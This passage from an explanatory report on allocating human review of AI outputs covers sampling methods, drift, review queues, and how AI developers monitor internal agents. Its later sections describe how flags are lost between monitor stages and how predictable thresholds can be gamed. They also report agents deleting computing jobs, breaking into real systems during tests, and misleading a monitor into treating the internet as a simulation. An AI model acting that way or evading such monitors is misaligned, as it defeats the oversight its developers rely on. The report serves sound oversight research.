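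Adding predictions to a random sample improves the estimate as much as about 120 extra reviews would, and the best selection probabilities double the effective number of reviews. The simpler rule gains nothing by itself here because it selects so few low-risk outputs that each error found among them counts as 78 errors. Mixing in random selection recovers nearly all of the possible gain.

The predictions also need to be probabilities. A model that could only label outputs "right" or "wrong" would label all 10,000 right, and adding those predictions to a random sample wouldn't improve the estimate.

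### Selecting from a batch or in sequence

The method has a batch version and a sequential one. In the batch version, the program has all the outputs before it sets any probabilities. It measures the model's uncertainty about each output, scales these numbers so that the probabilities add up to the budget, and then makes a random draw for each output. With the best probabilities in the example, the number of reviews would usually fall between about 457 and 543. This is a form of pool-based selection in which a high score makes a review more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

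In the sequential version, the program goes through the outputs in order and retrains the model as verdicts come in. It sets each output's probability of review from the model's current uncertainty, but also checks the number of reviews used so far against a plan that spreads them evenly. The plan allows 100 reviews in the first 2,000 outputs. If the team has already used 100 by then, the probability based on uncertainty drops to zero until the plan allows another review.

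By default, the program averages this probability with the constant 5% chance under random selection, so no output's chance falls below 2.5%. From time to time, it ignores uncertainty and uses however many reviews the plan allows, because a model that was always confident would otherwise leave reviews unused.

Although each choice depends on earlier verdicts, the estimate remains valid because the program fixes the prediction and the probability before the new verdict is available. A team has to record both then, since a retrained model would give different numbers later.

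Leaving an output unreviewed does much less harm when the goal is to measure the error rate than when it is to fix errors. The output's prediction still counts toward the estimate, and reviews of other outputs correct the predictions on average. The sequential version's main weakness is that its early predictions may come from a poorly trained model.

### How many labels the method saves

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch version on census data, protein data, and a survey about the 2020 US presidential election. They measured how many fewer labels it needed to produce a 90% confidence interval of the same width.

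| What they estimated | Labels saved compared with random selection without predictions | Labels saved compared with random selection with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's political messaging | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's political messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Relationship between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

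In three of the four cases, most of the saving in labels came from the predictions. For Biden's approval, a study that needed 100 labels without predictions would need about 20 with them, and about 15 if the items to label were also chosen more cleverly. A person's party and education are good predictors of their political opinions. Errors in AI outputs are probably harder to predict, so the savings are likely to be smaller. In the 10,000-output example, predictions alone save about 19% of the reviews.

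To test the sequential version, the researchers started with a survey model trained on only ten people and retrained it after every 100 responses. This method needed 30–35% fewer labels than random selection with predictions. But the model used with random selection was never retrained, so retraining may explain some or all of the reduction.

A later result supports this suspicion. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) ran the public code on the same survey and changed only the share of random selection. Entirely random selection gave slightly narrower intervals than the default equal mix. They found a similar pattern on two other real datasets and an artificial one.

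They also proved that if the program sets each probability without looking at the current output, their learning method settles on the highest constant rate that the budget allows. The batch experiments suggest that looking at the output can still help a lot, and the proof doesn't rule this out. But a team starting with an untrained monitor could reasonably select at random, retrain as verdicts arrive, and wait for evidence that the monitor's uncertainty scores are useful.

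### When the uncertainty scores are poor

Selecting by uncertainty can give worse estimates than selecting at random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this with the survey model trained on very little data. The model predicted some people's answers wrongly but with high confidence. Those people had very low sampling probabilities, so the few who were selected had an enormous influence on the estimate.

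Their remedy is to choose a point between the two kinds of selection. The new probability is proportional to

(uncertainty-based probability)^(1 − *ρ*) × (random-selection probability)^*ρ*

The program selects by uncertainty when *ρ* = 0 and at random when *ρ* = 1. It uses some early labels to estimate how wrong the predictions are, then picks the value of *ρ* with the lowest estimated variance. It also allows for error in its estimates of how wrong the predictions are, so it stays close to random selection when it has few early labels and moves towards selecting by uncertainty as the evidence improves.

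The researchers also tried this on texts that the language model GPT-4o had labelled for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated doubt often produced wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixed method was essentially never worse than either of the others. It depends on a setting for how much error to allow for in its own estimates, and a poor choice can make the selection too random or not random enough.

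*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the data to fit a smooth curve from uncertainty to selection probability, chosen to minimise the estimated variance, rather than assuming that the probability should double when uncertainty does. Ma and Candès used the method to compare how common enlarged hearts were in chest X-rays of patients above and below 40. Their estimate was about as precise as one from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels and no predictions.

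The best probabilities also depend on what the team wants to estimate. Suppose 9,000 outputs are in English and 1,000 in Welsh, with similar error rates and equally good predictions. To estimate the overall error rate, the team should sample both languages at 5%. To compare their error rates, it should review about 250 outputs in each language, which makes a Welsh output nine times as likely to get a review as an English one.

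Another safeguard is to divide the outputs into groups before sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) gives each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the outputs. Within each group, the method favours items with higher scores and weights the results to correct for this. A poor score can then distort which items are chosen within a group, but not how many labels each group receives.

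The six test datasets included some with very low error rates. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen by the method gave about as much precision as 900 random ones. With 50 labels from a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random selection, while sampling by score within groups was 1.65 times as efficient. On a smaller set of digits, however, grouping lowered the efficiency from 3.44 times that of random selection to 2.20 times.

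### A minimum chance for every output

A minimum sampling probability for every output gives reviewers a chance to discover types of failure that the monitor scores too low.

With a minimum of 1%, a type of failure that occurs 100 times reaches a reviewer at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each output has a 1% chance of being reviewed, a type of failure that occurs 300 times has a 95% chance of reaching a reviewer. In general, a failure needs to occur about 3/*π* times to have that chance, where *π* is the probability of review, so a minimum of 2.5% lowers the number needed to about 120.

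The organisation produces 1,000 outputs a day, so a failure that affects 1% of them occurs 300 times in a month, while one that affects 0.1% takes 300 days to occur that often. A 1% minimum chance of review offers hardly any protection against a disaster that happens once. Reviewers can also miss faults in the outputs they check. If they overlook 30% of faults, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the chance of noticing a failure at least once drops to 50% after 100 occurrences and 88% after 300.

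Giving every output the minimum chance of review takes at most 100 of the 500 reviews in the example. It takes fewer if the selection rule already gives many outputs a higher chance. With the best probabilities, it requires no extra reviews, because even low-risk outputs already have a 3.7% chance.

A minimum review probability of 1% is better for discovering failures than for measuring them. An error found at that probability counts as 100 outputs, so it alone adds about one percentage point to the estimated error rate. Finding out how common the failure is usually takes several reviews of similar outputs.

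Giving every output a minimum chance of review also makes a predictable threshold harder to game. If outputs scoring below 0.60 never reach a reviewer, someone who works out roughly what raises the score can stay below that level every time. Developers can unintentionally create the same problem by training an AI model to avoid flags from the monitor, since the model may learn to make errors that the monitor doesn't recognise.

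With a 1% minimum chance of review for each output, someone who stays below the threshold 100 times has a 63% chance of being reviewed at least once. The draws have to be unpredictable, because anyone who discovers that the team reviews every hundredth output can plan around it. Random review is a weak defence against someone who needs to succeed only once, since 99% of attempts below the threshold would go unreviewed.

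### Stale thresholds and stale pools

If drift raises scores overall, the threshold that selected 5% of outputs last month might select 10% today, and the reviews would run out by midday. The team would notice that, but it might not notice if the scores kept the same distribution and stopped predicting errors. A threshold that adjusts to the number of reviews left would keep the team within its budget but might send reviewers the wrong outputs.

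Ranking a pool has the same weakness because it uses the same scores. A pool can also contain too many old outputs. Suppose a team keeps six months of outputs and updated its AI system a month ago. A random sample of 50 would include only about eight from the current version. Old outputs are still useful for finding and correcting past mistakes, but a team that wants the current error rate should sample recent ones.

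Old verdicts cause a similar delay. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6% in the last week of a four-week period, the average for the period is only 3%.

The error rate can also rise because the model's inputs have changed, even if its performance has not. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), which studies how to choose labels for detecting a lasting change, points out that monitoring has to distinguish these two kinds of change. In the 10,000-output example, if the risky group grew from 10% of outputs to 20%, the error rate would rise from 3.9% to 6.8%, although neither group had become less reliable. The scores would show the risky group's growth without any reviews.

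If the error rate in the low-risk group rose from 1% to 4% instead, the overall rate would be 6.6%, and the scores might not change. Using the review probabilities that were best before the change, reviewers would find about 13 errors in that group instead of three. The estimate would still be right on average. Its standard error would rise to 1.04 points because the predictions had become worse, but it would still be lower than the 1.11 points from plain random review.

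### Spending labels on a changing stream

Uncertainty sampling tends to miss changes in outputs the model is confident about. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues explain in *Active learning with drifting streaming data* that the most uncertain items usually lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a program that selects only those items may miss a change elsewhere.

*Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (2011) presents strategies that combine uncertainty sampling with randomisation and rules for spreading labels over time. It reports that these strategies responded well to unexpected changes anywhere in the data.

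Other methods request more labels when something seems to have changed. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes one that uses ADWIN, a program that looks for a difference between older and newer results. The method lowers the uncertainty threshold by one fixed step when ADWIN gives a warning and by two steps when ADWIN detects a definite change. With a threshold of 0.60 and a step of 0.10, it would start requesting labels at 0.50 after a warning and at 0.40 after a definite change.

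This directs labels to the period when the team most needs them, but it depends on what data the detector receives. If the detector monitors only the verdicts on outputs above the threshold, it can't detect a new kind of error among those below. Detectors that use no labels avoid that restriction, but according to the survey they can hardly ever recognise a change in what counts as a correct answer. If a shop changes its returns policy but customers ask the same questions and the AI gives the same answers, nothing in the unlabelled data shows the change. Reviewing some low-scoring outputs at random provides labels that could reveal such errors.

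Teams also have to limit false alarms. If a team runs a separate test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 79% chance of at least one in a month. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that a team can run continuously without this problem. The test combines a small number of labels with model predictions to calculate a lower bound on the error rate, and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the level the team will tolerate. The paper proves that the limit on false alarms holds whatever the quality of the predictions, though good predictions can make the alarm come earlier.

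### Dividing human checks among tasks

An organisation often wants a separate error rate for each task its AI performs, and it may not know in advance where the AI is reliable. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide the checks. If the AI's reliability on every task were known, the best number of human labels for each task would be proportional to

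√(*w* × *A* / *c*)

Here *w* is the importance of the task, *c* is the cost of one label, and *A* is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. A task with four times the remaining variation gets twice as many labels. Suppose agent traces take 40 minutes to review, voice sessions take 7, and the two tasks are otherwise alike. The team should then review about 2.4 times as many sessions as traces, although traces will still take about 70% of the reviewers' time.

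Since *A* is unknown at first, the program collects a few labels for each task and estimates it. It then adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for tasks with fewer labels, and gives the next label to the task with the highest value of

*w* × *A* / (*c* × *n*²)

where *n* is the number of labels the task already has. If two equally important and costly tasks have ten labels each and their values of *A* are 4 and 1, the results are 0.04 and 0.01, so the first task gets the next label. The allowance keeps the program from neglecting a task that looked easy only because its first few labels happened to agree with the AI.

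In tests on artificial data, this method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal division to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. The remaining variation was ten times as large for the hardest questions as for the easiest, but labels are assigned in proportion to its square root, so the hardest questions received only about three times as many. Ye and his co-authors found larger gains in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, with error up to 40% lower than under equal division.

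This suggests that an equal division is a reasonable start when tasks are similar in importance and cost. The adaptive method also must be able to request a label for any task at any time, which is easy with a pool. With a stream, the team would have to wait for the next output from that task or change the sampling probability for each task.

When each task has only a few checked outputs, data from other tasks can help correct its estimate. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI judge that evaluates many outputs for every task, with a small human sample to measure roughly how biased the judge is. Correcting fully for the measured bias makes each estimate right on average but adds a lot of noise. The proposed method uses all the tasks to estimate how large the judge's biases usually are, then applies only part of the correction.

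In the simplest version, the share of the correction to apply is

(typical bias)² / ((typical bias)² + (standard error of the measured bias)²)

If the judge is typically off by 2 percentage points and the human sample measures the bias with a standard error of 4 points, the method applies 20% of the correction. The uncertainty about the bias then falls from 4 points to about 1.8.

This works well if the judge's biases are similar in size across tasks. If the judge understates the error rate by 10 points on one unusual task, the simple version would correct for only about 2 of those points. Ling and colleagues also describe a more flexible version that doesn't assume the biases follow a bell curve, but it too learns from the other tasks. For a task where a high error rate would be dangerous, a team should probably collect enough human reviews to estimate its error rate separately.

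## How do working systems combine the two, and how can one budget be divided?

Large review systems usually screen outputs one at a time for those that might need a person, then rank this smaller set to choose which ones a person reads. The screening is automatic because it has to handle every output that arrives.

### Facebook's queues

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook organised its content review at the time. Thousands of reviewers worked through "jobs", most of which began when a user reported a post or a classifier flagged one. Each job went into a queue of similar jobs, such as possible hate speech from one region.

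Whether a post became a job depended on that post alone, as in stream-based selection. But in one design the researchers simulated, a program also rechecked posts from time to time and queued any whose type, views so far and classifier score met set criteria. Because posts stayed on the platform, one that the program passed over in the morning could enter a queue in the afternoon if it had spread.

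Inside a queue, the system compared jobs. It ranked them with a formula and could reorder them as new information came in, such as a jump in views. One of the formulas was

priority = chance that the job will be escalated + α × (a term that grows with waiting time)

If α is zero, the jobs most likely to be escalated always go first, and the others may wait indefinitely. In the simulation, a higher α meant that fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the escalated ones waited longer.

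The comparison covered only part of the work, because each reviewer could take jobs only from queues that matched their skills. A serious post in one language could therefore wait while reviewers of another language worked through minor ones. Makhijani and colleagues don't give the number of jobs or the share that people reviewed, and their charts don't show the real scale.

In January 2025, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity content, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. For those less severe violations, users now do much of the initial selection that classifiers used to do.

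### Legal document review

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of hundreds of thousands. The collection is complete at the start, so lawyers can use pool-based selection throughout. They can follow Lewis and Gale's loop with relevance sampling, in which they read a batch of the documents most likely to be relevant, then the program retrains and reranks the rest before the next batch.

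The lawyers have no fixed number of reviews, so they need a rule for stopping. Stopping when a batch contains few relevant documents is risky, because a second kind of relevant document, with different vocabulary, may still be near the bottom of the ranking.

A safer rule starts with a random sample. Before the ranked review begins, lawyers read randomly chosen documents until they have found ten relevant ones, and they keep those ten out of the training data. The ranked review then continues until it has reached all ten. The chance that all ten lie within the first 70% of relevant documents that the ranking reaches is

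0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

so the lawyers can be about 97% confident that they have found at least 70% of what is relevant. If 1% of the collection is relevant, finding the first ten takes about 1,000 random reads.

Reviewers can also check a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones the ranking missed. Suppose they have found 4,500 relevant documents and 80,000 remain unread. If six of a random 1,500 unread documents are relevant, the best estimate is that 320 of the 80,000 are relevant and the review has found 93% of all relevant documents. The uncertainty is fairly wide, at roughly 87% to 97%.

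This method suits a search through old AI outputs after someone discovers a new kind of fault. It is less suited to daily review, because new outputs keep arriving and the review never ends.

### How AI developers monitor their own agents

AI companies use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and use other AI models to monitor those agents. In April 2026, Anthropic described its monitoring system in detail. One monitor checks only what the agent wrote. A second also checks the prompts, but it covers a sample of the traffic plus everything the first monitor flagged. The table describes the second monitor.

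| Step | What goes through | How the step selects |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 25% of exchanges with agent actions in the most common agent tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic | Item by item |
| Monitor | About 1% of monitored traffic | Item by item |
| Filter for false alarms | About 5% of flags | Probably item by item |
| Summaries of the most concerning actions | About 30 a week | By comparison |

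People read about 50 transcripts a week, including those flagged by the first monitor. Anthropic didn't publish the total volume of traffic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports 100,000 flags a week. If those flags come from the same system and all go through a filter this strict, about 5,000 remain, and people read about one in 100 of those.

A 25% sample of agent actions reaches more than 25% of tasks, because agents take many actions per task. If a task has ten actions and the program samples each independently, it has a 94% chance of picking at least one. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 2%.

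Faults can escape review at any step. Anthropic reports two incidents in which its model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a person, probably because the later steps focus on other risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another deletion, by an agent that no monitor covered. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared, and it had no monitoring record to show what the agent was trying to do.

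GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises the figures companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but not how often the later filters pass these attacks on to a human reviewer. The closest figure comes from a test in which Anthropic added only five staged transcripts to a day's traffic and the second stage passed on four. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring, though Tech Policy Press mentions a Google DeepMind roadmap for monitoring its internal agents.

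Anthropic also uses gates. People review most of the important code for model development and infrastructure before it enters the shared codebase. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after evaluations finished.

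### Going back to old transcripts

The new classifier followed incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

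Anthropic doesn't say how many of these transcripts people read. Reading all 9.2 million at 30 minutes each would take 4.6 million hours, so most of the checking had to be automatic, and the result depends on the AI reviewer's accuracy. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the first three incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But those that check an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that Anthropic considers most concerning, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the real internet as a simulation.

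Another search covered contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the biological weapons filters for this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting also stopped the system from recording flags, so nothing reached review. About 50,000 people had produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62, not counting deliberate safety tests, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

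The stream had failed completely for eleven months, and Anthropic could check what it had missed only because it had a stored pool. The search left 62 transcripts for people to read, not much more than the 50 in a normal week. A classifier can produce a short list because it is accurate or because it misses things.

### Dividing 400 reviews

An organisation that uses both gates and audits has to split its reviewers' time between them. Suppose it can do 400 reviews a day and reserves 100 for random sampling to find what the scores miss, leaving 300 for other reviews.

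Suppose also that the best candidates go first, and that each further review avoids less loss than the one before:

- the *n*th gate review avoids a loss of 10 × exp(−*n*/100)
- the *m*th audit review avoids a loss of 4 × exp(−*m*/200)

These curves are invented. The first gate review avoids a loss of about 10 and the 200th only 1.4, as might happen if few actions are both dangerous and irreversible. The first audit avoids a loss of only about 4, because some of the harm has already happened, but the value of audits falls half as fast.

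The total is highest when the last review of each kind avoids the same loss. If the last gate review avoided 3 and the last audit review 1, moving one review from audits to gates would gain about 2. So

10 × exp(−*n*/100) = 4 × exp(−*m*/200)

Taking logarithms gives

*n*/100 − *m*/200 = ln(10/4) ≈ 0.916

Multiplying by 200 and replacing *m* with 300 − *n* gives

3*n* − 300 ≈ 183

so *n* is about 161 and *m* about 139. The last review of each kind then avoids a loss of about 2.

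If the organisation has 600 reviews for gates and audits instead of 300, the last line becomes 3*n* − 600 ≈ 183. This gives about 261 gate reviews and 339 audit reviews, and the last review avoids only 0.73. Two of every three extra reviews go to audits because the value of audits falls more slowly. With fewer than about 92 reviews, all should go to gates.

The exact split matters less than having a reasonable one:

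| Gate reviews | Audit reviews | Total loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 945 |
| 200 | 100 | 1,174 |
| 161 | 139 | 1,196 |
| 150 | 150 | 1,194 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,133 |

An even split catches almost as many faults here as the best split, while giving everything to gates catches about a fifth fewer. By the same curves, if the organisation used the 100 random reviews for gates and audits too, the total would rise to 1,365. Reserving them therefore means catching 169 fewer faults a day, before counting any that the random reviews catch.

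The organisation doesn't have to fix the number of gate reviews in advance. It can send an action to a gate whenever review would avoid an expected loss of more than 2, then use the remaining reviews on the best audits in the evening. If only 150 actions pass the threshold, the other 150 reviews go to audits. With a fixed threshold alone, those reviews would go unused. Reviewers have to be available when the gates need them, or the waiting can undo the benefit.

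If the two kinds of review take different times, the organisation should compare the loss avoided per minute instead.

### Estimating the curves from past reviews

To estimate its own curves, an organisation needs to record, for each past review, the output's score at the time, the verdict, and the loss avoided by acting on the verdict. That loss is zero if the output was correct. For an audit, it includes only harm that had not yet happened when the audit took place.

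The organisation can then sort each day's reviews by score and average the loss avoided in each range of ranks over several weeks. Suppose the top 50 gate reviews avoided an average of 7.8 each, and those ranked 101 to 150 avoided 2.9. The average fell by a factor of about 2.7, or roughly *e*, over 100 places, which gives the 100 in the first formula. With more ranges, the organisation can plot the logarithm of the average against rank. If the points don't lie close to a straight line, the exponential curve is wrong, and the organisation should use the averages directly.

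Past reviews are least informative about outputs just below the old cutoff, which matter most when deciding whether to add reviewers. Random reviews provide some evidence about these outputs, though serious faults may be too rare to estimate precisely. A direct test is to move 20 reviews a day from gates to audits for a month and compare the losses those 20 reviews avoid in each use.

Facebook's researchers preferred simulation to live trials, partly because its reviewers worked on several queues and a trial on one would have affected the others. Their program replayed past jobs with the recorded verdicts, review times and growth in views, and could vary the number of reviewers. One simulation compared two ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable jobs. A strict ranking of A, then B, then C did better when reviewers were scarce,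 but with more reviewers, giving 60% of requests for work to A and C together and 40% to B did better.

This doesn't show that percentages are better than rankings for a large team, because the second method also put C ahead of B within its 60% share, while the strict ranking left C until last. A ranking of A, C, B might have done better than both.

### Does review load outgrow the reviewers?

AI output can grow by a percentage every year, while an organisation that hires reviewers at a steady pace adds about the same number each year. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that if this continues, the load must eventually exceed capacity. If the load starts at *W* and grows at a rate *g*, and capacity starts at *C* and grows by a fraction *a* of that each year, this happens when

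*W*(1 + *g*)^*t* > *C*(1 + *at*)

Extra reviewers raise *C* but don't change *g*, so they only delay the point at which the load exceeds capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years.

Suppose an organisation's outputs double every year, and it needs to review 5% of them, which is 50 a day at first. It can review 60 a day at first, and six more a day each year. Automatic screening can reduce the share that people need to review.

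| Change in the share that needs human review | When the load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | After about 4 months |
| Falls by half, once | After about 18 months |
| Falls by 90%, once | After about 4 years |
| Falls by 40% every year | After 2 years |
| Falls by half every year | Never |

Even a very large single improvement in screening only delays the problem. Repeated improvements can prevent it if they keep up with growth in output. The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on whether the number of *required* reviews keeps growing faster than capacity, and growth in output alone doesn't determine that.

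Long delays can also start before the load exceeds capacity. In a Facebook simulation, reassigning a queue raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343.

Output is growing in some places. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a month in which Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. But the paper limits its argument to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts, whereas a company that runs its own agents can run fewer of them.

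Anthropic did something similar in 2026. It was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after they were fixed.

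*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why the gap between necessary and actual oversight could widen or narrow. AI could produce more work to check while companies employ fewer researchers who understand that work. But AI could also make fewer errors, leave more detailed logs than people do, and free researchers' time for review. The paper recommends that companies measure how researchers spend their time and how many defects escape review, which would show more than a count of outputs.

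Some evidence suggests that people need to step in less often. According to jc-aiwiki, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, human interventions per session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Total interventions could still have risen if the number of sessions grew enough, and people may have intervened less even where they were needed.

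Some kinds of review don't have to grow with output. A random sample of 500 measures an error rate about as precisely for a million outputs as for 10,000. For audits, the team can keep reading the same number of top-ranked outputs, as Anthropic did when it read about 50 transcripts a week in both April and August 2026, though keeping the number constant doesn't show that 50 was enough. Gate reviews do grow with the number of dangerous actions, unless the organisation makes more of those actions reversible or allows fewer of them.

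*Flow-by-Flow* objects that when AI does the screening, someone still has to check the screening. This is true, but people can check a sample, which takes far less work than repeating the screening. The sample has to grow with the volume of outputs, however, if an organisation wants to limit the number of serious faults it misses and not just the percentage. Suppose it can tolerate ten a day. With 1,000 outputs a day, that is 1%, and about 300 random reviews without a serious fault would give 95% confidence that the rate is lower. With 10,000 outputs, ten faults are only 0.1%, and the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean reviews. At 100 random reviews a day, the check would take a month instead of three days.
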